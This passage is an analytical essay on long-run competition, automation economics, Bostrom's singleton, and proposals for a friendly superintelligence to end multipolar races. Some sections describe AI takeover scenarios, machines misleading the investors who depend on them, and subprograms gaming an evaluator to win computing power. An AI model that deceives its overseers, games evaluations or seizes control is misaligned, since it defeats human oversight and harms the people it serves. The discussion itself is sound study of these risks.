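The bolder claim is easiest to defend if caring about anything except growth is a handicap. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) contrasts agents that use some of their resources for things they value for their own sake, such as friendship, art and play, with agents that devote everything to competing. Our ancestors may have developed some of these tastes because a good dancer or storyteller attracted mates and allies. If people found an easier way to prove their abilities, those who still danced would be wasting time they could have used to compete. Competition might also remove consciousness, if minds without it worked more efficiently. Bostrom uses the phrase "Disneyland with no children" in *Superintelligence* for a society that has technological marvels but nobody left to enjoy them.

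How quickly would the pure competitors win? Suppose that they start with 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvest all their returns. The spenders start with the other 99 per cent, earn the same rate of return *r*, and use a tenth of their returns for things they value. The competitors will own half of all wealth after *t* years, where

((1 + *r*) / (1 + 0.9*r*))^*t* = 99.

At a 5 per cent return, the competitors' advantage is less than 0.5 per cent a year, and they need about 963 years. At a 100 per cent return, they need about 90 years. The time also depends on how much the spenders spend.

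| Share of returns spent | Years until competitors own half, at a 5% return | At a 100% return |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,650 | 917 |
| 10% | 963 | 90 |
| 50% | 191 | 16 |

These figures suggest that the danger is real but slow, and spenders who use only a tenth of their returns could still own most of the wealth when limits on energy end rapid growth. If energy use grew in step with wealth, then at a 100 per cent return it would rise from today's level to the Sun's entire output in about 47 years. The competitors would own only about a tenth of all wealth by then. To reach half, they would need total wealth to grow about another trillionfold, and energy from the nearest stars would add little towards that. At a 5 per cent return, energy use would reach the same limit after about 690 years, when the competitors would own about a fifth. Wealth can grow without using more energy, but probably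 not by enough for the competitors to own half.

The spenders could also reinvest everything now and paint later, much as a patient paperclip maximiser could put off making paperclips. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, made a similar argument in *Spreading Happiness to the Stars Seems Little Harder than Just Spreading* (2012). People cannot put off all their spending, because they have to eat. But if feeding and housing everyone takes a tenth of the world's output now, it would take only about a hundredth of one per cent after output had doubled ten times. A competitor who let people starve to save that amount would grow only slightly faster.

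So gradual growth at different rates is probably not the main threat. War is a bigger one, because a small advantage can decide who survives, and the losers may not keep even a small share. The bottom row of the table also matters, because many people now spend nearly everything they earn. If returns rose sharply, those who kept doing so would have a tiny share of the world's wealth within a few decades.

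### Hanson's economy of copied minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes a world in which competition has gone much further, but the competitors are still human in a sense. Engineers have learned to scan a brain in enough detail to run it as a program, which he calls an em. An em thinks and feels like the person scanned. It can also be copied, and the most important consequence of copying is its effect on wages.

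Suppose a good lawyer earns $100 an hour and the hardware to run a copy of her costs $5 an hour. Anyone with the right to copy her can make $95 an hour from a copy. More copies will compete for the work, and the wage will fall until it is barely above $5. Human lawyers' wages can stay high for decades because training a lawyer takes years and raising one takes longer, but a copy with twenty years' experience can be ready as soon as a computer is free.

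Employers would copy the best workers, so Hanson expects most ems (emulated human brains) to be copies of a few hundred people. Many would exist for only a few hours, to finish one task. The economy might double every month or so, and ordinary people would think far too slowly to find work. Hanson expects them to live on their investments, which would grow as fast as the economy. People with no investments would have to rely on charity.

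This future is better for human values than Land's, because ems begin with human feelings and could enjoy each other's company. Hanson suspects that they would mostly find their lives worth living. But selection would favour people who want little except to work, and it could keep favouring them with each round of copying. Few people would choose this on reflection for their children. An em who wanted to work less could not easily do so, because somebody would replace him with a cheaper copy of a keener colleague.

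### Living on capital

Hanson's retirees suggest a reply to all these worries, which is that people own the machines and could live on the profits. Together they could be far richer than today without working, but the difficulty is that they do not own the machines equally.

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow for generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that he was probably wrong about the past and right about the future. In the past, production required both capital and labour. They give the example that when there are more hammers than hands to use them, hammers lose value and hands gain it. A machine that can use a hammer without a worker removes this limit on inequality.

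Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily capital can take the place of labour. If it is σ, a standard model gives

capital's income ÷ labour's income = a constant × (capital per worker)^(1 − 1/σ).

Suppose that labour starts with 60 per cent of all income and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold.

| σ | Labour's share of income afterwards | Wages, as a multiple of today's |
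|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 60% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 13% | 4.6 |

When σ is above 1, economists call capital and labour gross substitutes, and labour's share shrinks as capital accumulates. Workers in the bottom row have become much less important to the economy, as in the mild outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, but they are not poor, since they earn more than four times as much as before.

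Wages are in more danger if a machine can do a worker's whole job. *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), by the economist Pascual Restrepo, studies an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Nobody will pay an accountant more than it costs to have a computer do the same accounts. So wages end up tied to what the computing power needed to do the same work could earn elsewhere, while the economy grows as people add more computers. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, and output would hardly drop if everybody stopped working. Workers can still earn something, but whether they can live on it depends on the price of food, and of the land and energy that machines may also need.

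Shareholders would gain from this, but many households own almost nothing. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Trammell argues that the privatisation of returns is already concentrating wealth. Ordinary savers with index funds cannot buy shares in companies that stay private. Patel's summary of the essay ends with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors controlling all the galaxies. This forecast is extreme, but the savings table above shows how patience could matter more than the size of the initial investment.

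The published replies question the intermediate steps in this argument. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) disputes the claim that labour's share will go to zero, and says such scenarios conflate many separate questions, including how fast equipment wears out. Wear matters a great deal because it reduces what owners earn. Suppose computers earn 25 per cent of their value a year before wear, and lose 20 per cent of their value to wear. Their owners earn 5 per cent. If adding more computers pushed the return before wear down to 20 per cent, the owners would earn nothing and stop adding them. Endless accumulation therefore requires machines that can produce their own replacements cheaply enough to keep the return up. This might happen if robots could build robots and the factories that make them, but that is an assumption about technology, and owning capital does not guarantee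 it.

### Whether ownership would mean anything

*Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that economic debates about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. Anyone who expects to live on capital assumes, for example, that machines, or the people who command them, would keep honouring shares bought before machines took over most of the work.

Hanson thinks humans might keep their property even when the economy no longer needs their work. Today's workers could seize the savings of retired people, who are weaker and produce little, but they hardly ever do. They expect to retire themselves, and a law that let them rob pensioners would make their own savings unsafe. Ems or machines with savings might protect human property for the same reason. However, workers also love their parents, and pensioners can vote. Machines might find a way to stop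 protecting human property without endangering their own, much as colonists often took land from native peoples while respecting each other's deeds.

Kulveit and colleagues cite two sources of doubt. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2018 that machines might compete so strongly for resources that people could not afford necessities, and that people might be too weak to defend their property. Beren Millidge points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, even though they had started with most of the wealth. His example is better evidence that owners can lose power than that they can be ruined, since many landowners stayed comfortable for generations, some because their land held coal. But the entrepreneurs who displaced them were also human, obeyed much the same laws, and sometimes married into their families.

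Property could also fail to protect owners while the law remained intact. The investors in Christiano's story keep all their shares, and no court rules against them, but they depend on machines to tell them what their companies are doing. If those machines mislead them, ownership gives them little more than a record of their wealth. So the reply works if the machines are honest and reasonably loyal, and the argument about alien goals is a reason to doubt that they would be.

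### Paying for human company

People may also want some things only from other people. Chess programs have been stronger than the world champion for about two decades, but spectators still prefer to watch human players. Parents might always want a human teacher for their children, and some diners will pay for a human waiter. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, which answers Trammell and Patel from a content producer's point of view, is hopeful about such work but concedes that this may be wishful thinking.

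To see what such demand would be worth, suppose that one person in ten owns all the machines, the other nine live by selling human services, and everybody spends a fifth of their income on those services. The nine workers would together earn a quarter as much as the owner, mostly from the owner's spending and the rest from each other's. Each worker would therefore earn one thirty-sixth of the owner's income. If machines had made the owner a thousand times richer than an average person today, that would be a very good living, at least for buying anything that machines can make plentifully.

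But the demand for human service comes from people. Machines would not need waiters, and an agent that reinvests everything would not hire musicians. If people's share of the world's wealth fell to 1 per cent, human services would be about a fifth of 1 per cent of the economy. Selling services to each other also would not help people outbid buyers who want farmland for data centres. This kind of work could make an unequal society more pleasant and give its members something to do, but it depends on customers still having money and on land still being for sale.

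### Voting for redistribution

If ownership is too unequal, voters can tax the owners. Trammell and Patel call a global progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from becoming extreme, a claim Economic Forces also disputes. The tax would have to be global because investors could move their money out of any country that tried it alone. In Critch's story, countries with looser rules attract the production web's companies and boom, until the stricter countries give in. Data centres are harder to move than bank deposits, though, because they need land and power. Nintil, arguing against Alexander, also pointed out that countries have kept quite different tax rates so far.

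Most rich countries already pay pensions, and they could pay everybody a share of the profits from AI in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues object that once a government no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes, it would lose little by ignoring them. It might continue the payments for a while out of habit or kindness, but people would have no way to insist on them.

Norway is a partial answer to this objection. It grew very rich from oil it found in 1969 but stayed democratic, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. So a government's dependence on taxpayers may matter more for establishing a democracy than for keeping one. If that is right, countries that are democratic when machines replace workers have a good chance of staying so. But the Norwegian government still needs Norwegians to staff its police, courts and army, and no democracy has yet been able to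 do without its citizens in these roles. Redistribution therefore looks easiest to arrange early, while workers can still strike and soldiers can refuse orders.

### What the labour data show

The evidence that AI has begun to affect employment is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs, although overall employment kept growing. One plausible reason is that AI does the routine work firms used to give to beginners, while experienced staff have knowledge that isn't written down. Falling demand for programmers after the hiring boom of the early 2020s could also explain part of the gap.

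Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, however, found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or working hours, even in exposed jobs, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked surveys of Danish workers to official records. Their data cover the first two years after ChatGPT's release, when the systems were far weaker and few firms had reorganised around them. Denmark's labour laws also differ from those of the United States, so both findings could be right.

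Neither result is much evidence about an economy that no longer needs people. A gap among young workers could close as they move into other jobs, as weavers and typists eventually did. Good employment figures would not be very reassuring either. Kulveit and colleagues show a simple model, based on work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise while machines take over more and more tasks, because the remaining tasks are valuable and only people can do them. Wages then collapse shortly before machines can do the last tasks, after years of record pay that would give workers no warning.

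Better evidence would come from the industries that make the machines. Trammell has discussed with Forethought how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. One sign would be a steady fall in the human work needed to build a chip factory, a power station or a robot, including the work of making their parts. As long as every data centre depends on the work of thousands of engineers, electricians and miners, its owners have a practical reason to keep those workers fed.

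## What a singleton is and how it would end competition

The fish farmers and the firms in an automated economy are both stuck because nobody above them can change the rules for all of them at once. A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can do this. The agency has at least two powers: it can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

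### Five hard cases

A democratic world republic could be a singleton even though voters can remove its government. The singleton would be the republic, not the party in office, and whoever wins an election takes over the same army, courts and tax office. The republic would lose its power to prevent threats to its supremacy only if, say, a province could break away or the generals could take over. But Bostrom says that even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent colonies in space within reach.

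The United States has come closer to being a singleton than any other country. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American atomic monopoly from 16 July 1945, when the United States tested the first bomb, to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. Even then, the United States had neither power. It could not tax Soviet citizens or decide who governed Poland, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

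The United States may have had a decisive strategic advantage, enough to take over the world if it chose. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, there was serious discussion at the time of building up the arsenal and then threatening to use it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says the country held back because the moral, economic, political and human consequences of starting a nuclear war would have been too severe. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks the country probably did have a decisive advantage and did not press it, but wanted to hear from someone who knows the history better. The advantage may not have been decisive, since the United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and the Soviet Union had just survived an invasion that ruined far more cities than a dozen bombs could have.

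The United Nations includes nearly every country, but its members keep their own armies. It cannot tax, so it depends on their contributions, and it cannot make a powerful member obey. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the International Atomic Energy Agency to show how such bodies work. The agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds them trying to build weapons. A country that wants a bomb badly enough can do without the help. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later.

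A moral code could also be a singleton, without anyone needing to be in charge. Bostrom imagines a code that tells its followers to give each other preferential treatment. Suppose keeping the code costs a person $10 a day, and other followers' favours are worth $30 a day if everybody keeps it and proportionally less if fewer do. If people can always recognise an outsider, followers gain by giving up the code when fewer than a third of people keep it. Once more than a third do, outsiders gain by joining, until everyone keeps it.

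Outsiders could also pretend to keep the code. If people detect pretenders only half the time, an outsider gains by being sincere only once two-thirds of people keep the code. If they detect fewer than one pretender in three, an outsider never gains by being sincere. This is why Bostrom makes the example depend on monitoring. A code that everybody kept and could monitor would have the first power, since anyone who broke it would lose everyone else's favours. It would have the second only if it were detailed enough. A code against murder and theft would not settle questions of tax or territory, and states that kept it could still have an arms race.

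The world market is an optimiser, since it moves land, labour and energy from one use to another all over the planet, but it is not a singleton. It cannot stop governments from withdrawing from it. The Soviet Union kept most of its economy out of it for decades, and governments close parts of it whenever they impose sanctions. Even if a shared code can count as an agency, the shared pursuit of profit is not enough to make the market a singleton. Bostrom says that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, whereas the fish farmers all pursued profit and ended up with a dirty lake and no profit.

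A singleton could be a world government, a superintelligent machine, or a set of cultures that had independently come to hold the same values. Life under a singleton need not be uniform. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, whose citizens pursue different goals under one state. A machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, so that people hardly noticed it from day to day, and it might encourage variety on purpose. He warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and meddlesome as a large bureaucracy, though some would be.

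### Changing what competition rewards

A singleton could leave people competing and still decide where the competition leads. Football leagues do this on a small scale. In 1981 the English league began giving three points for a win instead of two, to encourage attacking play. Clubs competed as hard as before but had less reason to play for a draw. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could reshape the "fitness function" of a whole population, the rule that determines which members multiply.

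The pure competitors, who reinvest everything, and the spenders, who use up a tenth of their returns, show how little this might take. At a return of *r*, the competitors' wealth grows each year by a factor of 1 + *r* and the spenders' by 1 + 0.9*r*. Now suppose a singleton takes a tenth of the competitors' returns and spends the money on something other than investment. The competitors' wealth then grows by

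1 + *r* − 0.1*r* = 1 + 0.9*r*,

which is exactly how fast the spenders' wealth grows. Each group's share stays the same for ever, whatever *r* is. The table shows what other levies would do if the return is 5 per cent and the competitors start with 1 per cent of all wealth.

| Levy on competitors' returns | Competitors' yearly growth | Spenders' yearly growth | Competitors' share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
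| None | 5% | 4.5% | Reaches half after 963 years |
| 5% | 4.75% | 4.5% | Reaches half after 1,923 years |
| 10% | 4.5% | 4.5% | Stays at 1% |
| 20% | 4% | 4.5% | Halves about every 145 years |

If the spenders began to use half of their returns, the levy would have to rise to half as well. Calculating the levy would be easier than administering it, because someone would have to decide what counts as valuable spending. Competitors would have every reason to pass off investment as valuable spending, for example by calling a new factory a theatre.

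The levy also has to reach everyone. If a competitor moved his wealth beyond the singleton's reach, it would grow at 5 per cent again. Ordinary governments already change what competition rewards within their borders. One could save the fish farms, for example, by fining each farm $300 a month for running without a filter. But nobody can fine the governments. Most of Bostrom's examples of problems that may be unsolvable without a singleton are of this kind. They include arms races, which he points out are costly even without a war.

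### Burning the cosmic commons

Space would be the hardest place to collect a levy, and Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models what might happen there without one. In the model, colonists send "seeds" to distant stars. A seed that lands safely grows into a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, so each star goes to whoever lands first. Colonists have different goals and are free to pursue them.

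Suppose each flight covers ten light years at half the speed of light, and one seed in a hundred survives it. A patient colony builds for 180 years and then launches 1,000 seeds, ten of which found new colonies. A hasty colony launches only 100 seeds after 80 years, and one of them founds a new colony. Since the flight takes 20 years, the patient colonists advance ten light years every 200 years, and the hasty ones do so every 100. The patient colonists soon become far more numerous, but the hasty ones occupy the frontier.

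Hanson's general argument is that a frontier where colonies usually have more than one surviving daughter cannot last. Some colonists could launch a little sooner, still keep up their numbers and pull ahead of the rest. In the end, the colonists at the front are those who maximise

*x* / *T*, subject to *N* / *A* ≥ 1,

where *x* is the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, *T* is the time between them, *N* is the number of seeds a colony launches, and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive. At the frontier, on average, just one seed from each colony survives. Sturdy seeds become extremely valuable in such a race. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a flight and the danger is the same all the way, then one in a million will survive if the seeds can penetrate twice as far.

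This result does not depend on what the first colonists wanted. Some may have meant to fill the galaxy with music, but those who stopped to do it fell behind those who kept going. *The Great Filter* says that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate "become outnumbered by others".

In Hanson's model, the frontier moves on so quickly that it can leave behind large regions with plenty of unused resources, including lone untouched stars like ours, even though the paper's title suggests that the colonists burn up everything. Wei Dai objected in 1998 that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders, so the interior might be relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that it would stay untouched for long but said that one would need a model to see. *Space races* raises a different difficulty for Hanson's model, in which colonists make many short flights and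 selection has many generations to act on. If seeds can cross very long distances in one flight, there are few generations, and competition might have a different effect.

A singleton could remove the reward for leaving first by deciding who owns each star before anybody leaves. It would have to act early, since it is hard to see how anyone could police seeds already travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hanson (2003) later made the general point on a mailing list, writing that short of "unified control over the universe" nobody can take over evolution in the long run.

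### Whether a singleton is likely

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. He sees a long trend towards larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international organisations, and thinks extending it leads to a singleton. Better surveillance, lie detection and artificial intelligence might make one easier to establish, though cryptography might make some kinds harder. Whoever gained a decisive lead in a new technology could use it to stop others from catching up. People might also come to want a singleton after a catastrophe, just as the League of Nations and the United Nations were founded after world wars.

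The historical trend is the weakest of these reasons. Assadi observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world and that there have been many competing entities throughout history. One could just as easily extend that pattern into the future. The trend towards larger units is also not steady. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires broke up.

The last step, to a single world state, might also differ from the earlier ones. States have often merged or conquered their neighbours because they feared a rival, and that fear helps hold a large state together. A single world state would lack this reason to stay united, which two remaining blocs would each still have. Still, the fact that nobody has ruled the world so far is not very strong evidence that nobody could. The Romans, for example, could not have governed Peru even if they had known about it.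 Assadi similarly concedes that for most of history the technology for a world government capable of solving global coordination problems did not exist.

Conquest by one fast-growing country is perhaps easier to imagine than gradual union. Assadi recalls that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95. But the second change is much larger. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The same relative growth would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76, and reaching 95 would require relative growth of about 108-fold.

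Even 95 per cent might not be enough, because a small country with nuclear weapons can threaten enough damage to make attacking it not worthwhile. Assadi therefore looks closely at whether future weapons will favour attack or defence. If one country learned to block nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer the world without being much richer than the others. If defence became much easier than attack, a singleton would be harder to create by force but also less necessary, because communities that no rival could conquer could spend their returns however they liked.

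For the long-term future, how long a singleton lasts matters more than how soon it forms. Suppose a singleton has a 1 per cent chance of forming in any century without one. If singletons never dissolve, the chance of having one is 63 per cent after 10,000 years and almost 100 per cent after 100,000 years. But if a singleton has a 10 per cent chance of dissolving each century, the world will have one only about 9 per cent of the time in the long run. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable once formed, because the technology that helped create it could also prevent challenges from within. Assadi is less sure, and points out that a world government that lasted a million years and then broke up would still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life.

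### Whether a singleton would stay single

In one sense, a singleton cannot lose a civil war, because an authority that could lose one would lack the first of Bostrom's powers. In practice, it is uncertain whether any authority could keep that power for a very long time. Human rulers have rarely kept it for more than a few centuries. Threats can arise before they take power, since, as *Superintelligence* notes, people who plan to seize the world must worry about "being overthrown by some smaller coalition of insiders". A world government would also inherit the quarrels of the states it replaced, so wars between countries could become rebellions.

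A machine in sole control might still have parts that compete with each other. Suppose it gives more computing power to whichever of its programs made the best forecasts last year. A program that put some of its effort into impressing the evaluator could gain more computing power than an equally good forecaster that did not. Some of Land's readers fear that this would go on until the parts that sought only power had taken over the whole machine. This could happen without outside rivals, because selection can work on anything that varies and gets copied.

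The machine could defend itself by comparing its parts with saved copies and restoring any that had changed. If three independent checks each miss a corrupted part one time in a thousand, all three will miss it only one time in a billion. But if all three checks are run by copies of the same program, they may miss the same errors, and the second and third would then add very little. So a singleton might last an extremely long time without being perfectly stable, depending on how different its checks are.

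Hanson (2008) notes that genes can coordinate within a body, while genes, creatures and tribes compete with little coordination on larger scales. Cancer is a useful comparison because it shows that even coordination within a body sometimes breaks down. A cell that divides when it should not leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and those descendants compete for the body's resources until they kill it. Bodies have defences, such as immune cells that attack tumours and genes that make damaged cells destroy themselves.

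These defences can work on a very large scale. Elephants have many more cells than people, and any cell can turn cancerous, yet elephants do not seem to get more cancer. One likely reason is that they have about twenty copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from dividing, where people have one. This gives some hope that a large singleton could keep its parts in order. However, elephants acquired their extra copies because animals with weaker defences died young. A singleton could not acquire defences this way, because there would be no other singletons to select among. It would have to foresee how its own parts might turn against it, or at least survive the first few times they did.

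Distance makes this harder. If a colony 50,000 light years away began to drift from the singleton's goals, the centre could not find out for 50,000 years, and its response would take at least as long to arrive. No government could rule a galaxy by sending orders, so each colony would have to hold the same goals and enforce them locally. A singleton on this scale would have to work more like the moral code than like the world republic. Bostrom allows for several singletons in one universe if they are too far apart ever to affect each other, but colonies that can still send each other fleets don't meet that condition, however distant they are.

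Jessica Taylor has suggested how a regime could last without holding its members by force. Land's political essays favour a world of many small states, run like businesses, in which people can leave a bad government for a better one and badly run states fail. States would learn how to govern from this competition. Taylor asks what would happen if one regime became good enough at predicting those lessons to adopt the best policies before any outside state did. It could test rival policies internally, perhaps in simulation. Someone who left would find nothing better elsewhere and would lose the advantages of belonging to something large. The competition Land favours might then end in the kind of single order he wants people to be able to escape.

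The regime would have to be very good at predicting, and people also leave countries for reasons that have nothing to do with efficiency, as the Pilgrims did when they sailed to America. The argument is also less comforting than it looks, because a regime that imitated outside competition perfectly would reach the same results and stop spending a tenth of its returns on art and friendship. If it protected that spending with a levy, the pure competitors would have a reason to leave, and the regime would have to stop them.

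## The claim that a friendly AI could stop the runaway

No human authority has kept all its rivals in check for long, so Yudkowsky and Alexander have both proposed that a friendly AI do it instead. A friendly AI is a superintelligence whose final goals are good for people. It would become powerful enough to set the rules for everyone and would use this power to end the competition.

A lot has to go right for a friendly AI to stop the runaway. Somebody must work out what its goals should be and build it with those goals before anybody else builds a superintelligence with worse ones. Its lead must then grow until nobody can challenge it. The AI must find and stop its rivals without causing a catastrophe, and still have its original goals afterwards.

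### The operating system and the gardener

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought a friendly AI would probably turn itself into a "Sysop", an operating system for the whole solar system. His main argument compares building superintelligences to turning over cards from a deck. If each new superintelligence sets up its own well-defended community, most superintelligences may be benevolent, but sooner or later one will be an aggressor and will seize everything the others have not already secured. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance that at least one has appeared passes 50 per cent with the 69th superintelligence and 99 per cent with the 459th.

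This assumes the odds stay about the same from one machine to the next. If builders learned from experience and the chance halved with each new machine, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. But careful builders cannot make a reckless one learn, and his machine would still carry the original odds.

Impregnable defences would protect benevolent communities from an aggressor, but outsiders could not stop somebody from creating millions of people inside his own community and torturing them. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a Sysop whether or not defence turned out to be easier than attack.

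Yudkowsky did not expect a friendly AI to meddle in people's lives. Someone who hated interference could do what he liked with his own property, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the laser would not work. Yudkowsky also sketched a rule for copying, which drives wages down in Hanson's economy. Everyone alive would get an equal share of the solar system, and anyone who created a new person would have to give them enough computing power to live on. Someone who owned enough for a thousand lives could create at most 999 other people and still have enough to live on.

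The machine would have to predict whether a Sysop would do more good than a set of independent communities, and it might conclude that no single authority is safe. The programmers would not decide any of this in advance.

Alexander reached a similar proposal thirteen years later by thinking about multipolar traps. An authority over everyone in a trap can end it, as a government could by fining the fish farmers. But a local authority still competes with those outside its borders. A country that bans a dangerous technology may have to adopt it when its neighbours do, or spend more and more on keeping them out. So Alexander wants a "Gardener" over the entire universe, with no outside competitors. A human king could not do the job because he needs generals and officials, who have rivals of their own. Alexander thinks a superintelligence could, if it improved so quickly that it left everyone else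 far behind.

The weak step in this argument is the move from a local garden to a universal one. Pure competitors might need centuries to overtake people who spend some of their returns, so a garden could last a very long time if its neighbours did nothing more than grow faster. Alexander's argument is much stronger if the neighbours can conquer the garden or release something into it that copies itself.

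### Coherent extrapolated volition

Alexander's gardener has to share human values, but Alexander does not explain how a machine could find out what they are. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* had proposed a method ten years earlier. The method starts from the difference between what a person chooses and what they want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B.

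To extrapolate a volition, the machine would build a detailed model of a person and predict what he would want after certain changes.

| Change | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|
| He knows more | Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for box B |
| He thinks faster | Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would prefer a simpler one after another week's thought |
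| He is more the person he wishes he were | Fred wants to kill a man he hates, but he also wants to become someone who hates nobody |
| He has grown up further with other people | His wishes develop through contact with others, not alone in a padded cell |

The machine would also have to judge how far to trust each prediction. A predicted wish has a lot of "spread" if the person could easily end up wanting something else. It is "muddled" if, for instance, he would want a banana only until he got one. Its "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to him as he is now.

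Next, the machine would look for extrapolated wishes that cohere, meaning that many people share them and few strongly oppose them. The majority would not always win. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but he says that a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. That would happen if, for example, each person in the minority counted seven times as much (70 against 60).

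Predictions about our very distant selves would count more as warnings than as instructions. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that those selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

All of this is only a starting point, which he calls the initial dynamic. Its most important task is to work out what humanity would want to replace it with, which might be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution or no machine at all. Within two days of writing the essay, he decided his rules about warnings and instructions might not belong in the initial dynamic, because they could make it too hard to replace.

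He wanted to include everyone so nobody would have a reason to fight over the machine. To test the idea, he asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and honestly wanted not to ruin the future. He would tell them not to trust their present selves and to include the whole world. He expected them to give him the same advice, since they could hardly persuade him to include only Muslims.

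The method could still produce terrible results. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refuses to write a bill of rights into the machine to prevent this, because he expects at least three of any ten rights he chose to be wrong. As a possible safeguard, he suggests a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the machine off. If the judge switched it off, the programmers could try again, but he would allow them only about three attempts, because anyone who kept trying until they liked the outcome would be choosing it themselves.

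The judge would struggle to decide because a good outcome might also look horrible. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even many abolitionists would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and a judge from their time might have pressed the switch.

### Whether anyone could build it

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* sets a clear standard, what living people would want on reflection, but it does not guarantee a single answer. If Anna and Ben would become friends in one prediction and enemies in another because of who spoke first, they might end up with different values in each. Yudkowsky concedes that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, and he would accept any final definition that gives people a good place to live. That seems reasonable if they are all good, but the programmers' choice of starting definition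 would then matter a great deal.

Predicting people could also cause harm, because a sufficiently accurate simulation of a person might itself be a person. Yudkowsky wanted to forbid such simulations, but he worried that the ban might bias the predictions or prevent the process from starting. He thought the machine should shut down safely if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict.

He thinks describing the goal is the easy part. He compares it to explaining why you want to fly to London, when you need an explanation of how an airliner works. The experiments on training show that even a language model that can describe what people value may not act on those values. So a friendly AI seems possible in principle, but nobody has shown how to build one, and the people trying may not have much time.

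### The race to be first

In 2004, Yudkowsky planned to finish a friendly AI before anyone else hastily built a machine that could only improve itself. But care takes time, so a careful team may lose the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety competing teams would give up to win.

In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who succeeds, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

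Suppose there are two teams, neither knows anyone's capability, and both have chosen safety *s*. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*. However, the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

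ε × *se*/*µ* = ε/2, so *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

If *µ* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety of 1/2, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and each team's expected utility is 1/4. This is another multipolar trap, because if both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time and its expected utility would have been 1/2.

The model gives the following risks for two teams with an enmity of 1. When *µ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

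| *µ* | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

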